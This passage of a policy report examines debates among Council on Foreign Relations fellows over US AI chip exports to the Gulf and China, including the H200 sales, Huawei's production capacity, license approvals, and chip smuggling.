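McGuire and Froman differ most on this point. Froman treated power and permits as the main limits on American AI, so data centers in the Gulf would add capacity that the United States could not build at home. McGuire treated chips as the main limit, so every chip sent to Abu Dhabi would leave one fewer for American data centers. Both shortages can exist at once, and the more important one may change from year to year. McGuire's argument applies most clearly to chips for G42 and Humain, because American companies would still control any chips they installed in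 the Gulf themselves.

### Has American technology bound the Gulf to Washington?

There is some evidence that the chip deals have brought the UAE closer to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for the United States in the war on Iran and its renewed promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. But the two countries were military partners long before the chip deals, so the chips may have had little to do with that support.

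Other signs suggest that the Gulf states are hedging. Lawfare noted in 2025 that an Emirati government platform ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Just Security reports that MGX, an Emirati AI investor, has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China in return for the July rule.

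The rule also gave up some of the leverage that had worked on G42 in 2024. Washington had used conditions in export licenses to limit Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers, but approved companies no longer need those licenses. BIS kept its separate controls on prohibited uses and users, and its November 2026 rule on remote access may close part of this gap. BIS can also remove a company from the approved list, but that is more drastic than attaching conditions to its next license.

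## Do CFR fellows think the United States should sell AI chips to China?

Most of the CFR fellows who have spoken about it think the United States should not sell AI chips to China. McGuire wants Washington to deny China all AI chips, and in December 2025 three colleagues joined him in criticizing the Trump administration's decision to sell China a powerful chip. Mallaby is the main skeptic, but his doubts are more about the whole strategy of denying chips to China than about any particular sale.

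### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits that BIS had set for China. According to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration blocked the chip anyway in April 2025, then let sales resume three months later. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department turned this into a regulation on January 13, 2026.

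The H200 is the best chip of the generation before Blackwell and has more than six times the H20's processing power. China was a tier 3 country under the Diffusion Rule, so it could not have expected to get the H200.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

The administration approved the sale partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious rival to Nvidia. If it was, the controls would hold China back less and less. A week after the announcement, McGuire tested whether Huawei was catching up in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by multiplying the power of each company's chips by the number it could make. He took the chips' specifications from plans both companies published in 2025.

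The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and by late 2027 they would be seventeen times as powerful. The Ascend 950 chips that Huawei planned to release in 2026 would have less processing power than its existing Ascend 910C. McGuire suspected that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was struggling to make the 910C, and that TSMC had illicitly made much of the silicon for the 910Cs already in use.

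Huawei's output is harder to estimate. The Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire therefore used two scenarios. The median one starts from the top of the public estimates, and the high one doubles it.

| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
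|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5 percent |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | about 4 percent |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | about 2 percent |

In the median case, Huawei's share is half as large. McGuire assumed Nvidia would grow 50 percent a year, slower than in 2025, when the company said it was doubling production.

The comparison uses advertised specifications and leaves out every other chip company. McGuire thought that correcting for either would make China look worse. Researchers at DeepSeek had found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. Google's AI chips also add far more to the American total than chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, add to China's. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, later found that three months after going on sale, Huawei's Ascend 950PR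 still lagged the H100, a chip from 2022.

McGuire's numbers are strong evidence that Huawei could not soon supply China with as much computing power as Nvidia could. They are weaker evidence of how good an AI model a Chinese company can build with the chips it has, and Mallaby's doubts start with that question.

### What did Washington get for the H200?

The day after Trump's announcement, CFR held a media briefing, published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025). Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, said the United States had given up the H200 without getting anything from China in return. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had met weeks earlier and already settled their trade in soybeans and critical minerals. Doshi attributed the decision largely to lobbying inside and outside the administration.

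Doshi thought the release of the H20 in July had followed the same pattern. China had not asked for that chip, and its government discouraged companies from importing it. He thought Beijing was holding out for something better, and that the H200 proved the tactic had worked. McGuire also considered the refusal a bargaining ploy. Another possible explanation, which Doshi also mentioned, is that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers from competition.

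Doshi also rejected the argument that sales to China would pay for American innovation. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips for both markets, and American customers were already buying all they could get, so each chip sold to China might mean one fewer for the United States and no extra revenue for Nvidia. But if Nvidia could supply more H200s than Americans wanted, selling the surplus to China would bring in new revenue.

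Brandt proposed renting computing power to China instead of selling it chips. Washington could cut off a renter at any time, customers would find it harder to secretly pass the computing power on, and each renewal would be a chance to renegotiate. American cloud companies would earn money, as would chipmakers. Brandt thought that if the administration insisted on supplying China, renting would serve its stated goals better than selling, but did not expect either to stop China from developing its own chips.

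McGuire later called Chinese companies' access to American clouds a loophole, so he and Brandt disagree about how far renting protects American interests. The administration did nearly the reverse of what Brandt suggested, approving chip sales and later restricting rentals in third countries.

Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow for technology and innovation, called the decision "almost the definition of an own-goal." He said China's military wants to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 and sees AI as part of its preparations, so American chips would help it at a dangerous time. He also doubted that cheap access to Nvidia's products would drive Chinese chipmakers out of business, because China had used subsidies and stolen intellectual property for decades to support its companies in other industries.

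Horowitz then offered the best defense of the sale he could think of. He has argued elsewhere, with Lauren Kahn, that AI competition is a marathon, not a sprint. If the contest lasts a generation, no single chip is critical and neither country can lock the other out, so Washington might as well let its companies earn the money.

At the briefing, McGuire conceded that a moderate number of H200s would matter much less than a very large number, because computing power comes from combining chips. He also conceded that the sale would make sense if AI turned out to be less important than people think, although he noted that the administration plainly did not believe this.

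He also worried about American allies. The Netherlands and Japan make some of the machines China would need to produce advanced chips, and they had asked why they should give up those sales while American companies kept selling China the chips. McGuire said they agreed to restrict the machines only after Washington restricted its own chips in October 2022. Selling the chips now would make that bargain harder to defend, and Huawei's weakness depends on the allies' restrictions.

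### Could limits make the sales safe?

The January 2026 regulation was meant to allow sales while controlling the risks. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire called it "strategically incoherent" because applying it faithfully would probably block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would not address the dangers that had led to the controls.

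Its main safeguard is that a company can send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. McGuire cited estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the cap for China would be about 1 million. The cap applies to each product separately, and Nvidia had probably also sold about 2 million H100s, which could allow another million.

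He estimated that 1 million H200s would raise the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent over what it could install using only its own chips, and that another million H100s would double that increase.

The 250 percent estimate depends heavily on Huawei's output, and McGuire's December figures imply a smaller increase. He treated 3 million H200s as about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026, so 1 million would be about 3 percent. He put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in his high case and about 2 percent in his median case. Adding 1 million H200s would therefore increase Huawei's total by roughly 75 percent in the high case and 150 percent in the median case. The increase would reach 250 percent if Huawei made only about 600,000 chips, or if its chips performed well below their specifications.

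On the podcast with Mallaby in March, McGuire was more cautious and said the H200 sales would probably add about as much as China could make in a year. Even the lowest of these figures would be a big change. One million H200s would also have more than three times the computing power of the largest AI data center operating in December 2025, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI and had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

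The regulation also relies on exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay any American order and that their Chinese customers will keep the chips away from the military. McGuire thought companies could not credibly promise to avoid delays while the world was short of the memory that AI chips need. The most likely buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which he said had documented ties to China's military and security services. But the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that a certification was knowingly false.

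McGuire disliked the precedent even more. If Washington applied the same 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, and the computing power it installed in 2027 would rise by more than 1,000 percent. He concluded that no policy could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should not sell China any AI chips.

### Mallaby's doubts

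Mallaby had backed the original controls in a long *Washington Post* essay. By the time he debated McGuire on a podcast, after a trip to China, he was "starting to have doubts." The episode's title includes the words "Chip Bans Aren't Working," which is blunter than anything he said about the controls.

His doubts started with DeepSeek, which released an impressive model in early 2025, more than two years after the controls began. McGuire said he was not surprised. A company could still build a fairly good model with relatively few chips, and private estimates put DeepSeek's real costs at around $500 million, which a state-backed effort could afford. He said the controls would hurt more as leading models required more chips, and pointed out that Chinese companies themselves keep saying they are short of computing power.

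Mallaby then questioned whether anyone could enforce the controls. Besides the cloud loophole, he mentioned smuggling and said only about three US officials were assigned to check goods bound for China. McGuire admitted that the system had holes and said he was still quite concerned about smuggling, but he saw this as a reason to tighten the controls.

Mallaby also doubted that a short lead was worth much. He estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and thought that how quickly companies and armies adopted AI might matter more. McGuire answered that faster adoption could not make up for being 18 to 24 months behind. If China really is faster at adopting AI, he added, the United States needs better models just to stay level. His reply depends on the United States having a longer lead than it had at the time. He expected the lead to grow because by 2027 or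 2028 China might lack the computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

In a two-hour meeting during Mallaby's trip, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told him that Huawei could make up for weaker chips by putting more of them in a data center. Mallaby added that Huawei still sold phones people wanted, even though it had lost access to the best chips. McGuire agreed that combining chips works, but said that Huawei could not make enough of them. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so a larger share of them are defective.

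Mallaby and McGuire also disagreed about what the controls were for. Mallaby thought many supporters in Silicon Valley had expected AI to start improving itself, after which whoever was ahead would win for good. The head of one major laboratory had told him that the controls only needed to slow China down for three or four years. Mallaby now found this theory too simple, because a law firm, for example, still has to get its clients' consent and secure their data before it can use a new model. McGuire said the Biden administration had never relied on the theory and had wanted the largest possible lead because AI would be valuable to the military and the economy in any case.

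In his last objection, which he considered the most interesting, Mallaby argued that in 2022 Washington could have treated the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and asked China to help contain it. By cutting off China's chips, he said, it instead made an enemy of the one country whose help it needed. He was especially worried about open models, because nobody can take them back once people have downloaded them. An American ban on such models would achieve little if China kept releasing them. He imagined a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and China would supply AI to other countries that agreed to safety conditions.

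McGuire said the Biden administration had considered cooperating with China and decided against it. He said Chinese officials saw arms control as a trick that had helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union, and he expected Washington to give away its technology and get nothing in return. Mallaby, however, had heard academics and company leaders in Beijing and Hangzhou seriously debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions.

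McGuire's best reply was that the two aims do not conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals during the Cold War, but they quietly cooperated on locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If China also fears AI-designed biological weapons, it has reason to cooperate whether or not it gets American chips. This weakens Mallaby's claim that Washington had to choose between them, but it does not show that China would have been as willing to talk after 2022 as before, and neither man could offer much evidence on that.

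### The licenses for China

When they spoke, McGuire believed that no H200s had reached China. Eight months later, Congress published figures showing that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered Nvidia and AMD chips, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

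BIS thus approved about a quarter of what companies asked for, and the total was close to the cap of 1 million H200s that McGuire had calculated. If all the chips were H200s and all arrived, the computing power China installs in a year would rise by about 220 percent based on his January estimate, or by 65 to 130 percent based on his December figures.

The list of buyers supports McGuire's criticism of the certifications. In January he had pointed out that Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the nearly 949,000 it wanted, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are also on the Pentagon's list, but some approved buyers were added only after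 BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped," so the boost to Chinese AI that McGuire predicted may not have happened yet. The number of requests suggests that Chinese companies badly want American chips, which fits his view of Huawei.

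### Megaspeed and smuggling

The Megaspeed case is more directly relevant to Mallaby's doubts about enforcement. US agencies said they had started investigating the company in 2024, according to a CNBC headline in the Council on Foreign Relations list of McGuire's press appearances. On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. They now need a license for any product covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse the license by default.

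BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even so, about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, a long time in an industry where Nvidia releases a new generation of chips almost every year.

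Megaspeed is also only one company. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This supports Mallaby's point that chips get past the controls, and McGuire's claim that Chinese chips are a poor substitute, since buyers would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia's chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

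McGuire compared a China that bought H200s with one that relied entirely on its own chips. If Chinese companies already have many smuggled or rented American chips, legal sales would add proportionally less than he calculated. There is no reliable public count of the smuggled chips. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for numbers at a hearing on December 3, 2026, and McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examined the questions that were still open.
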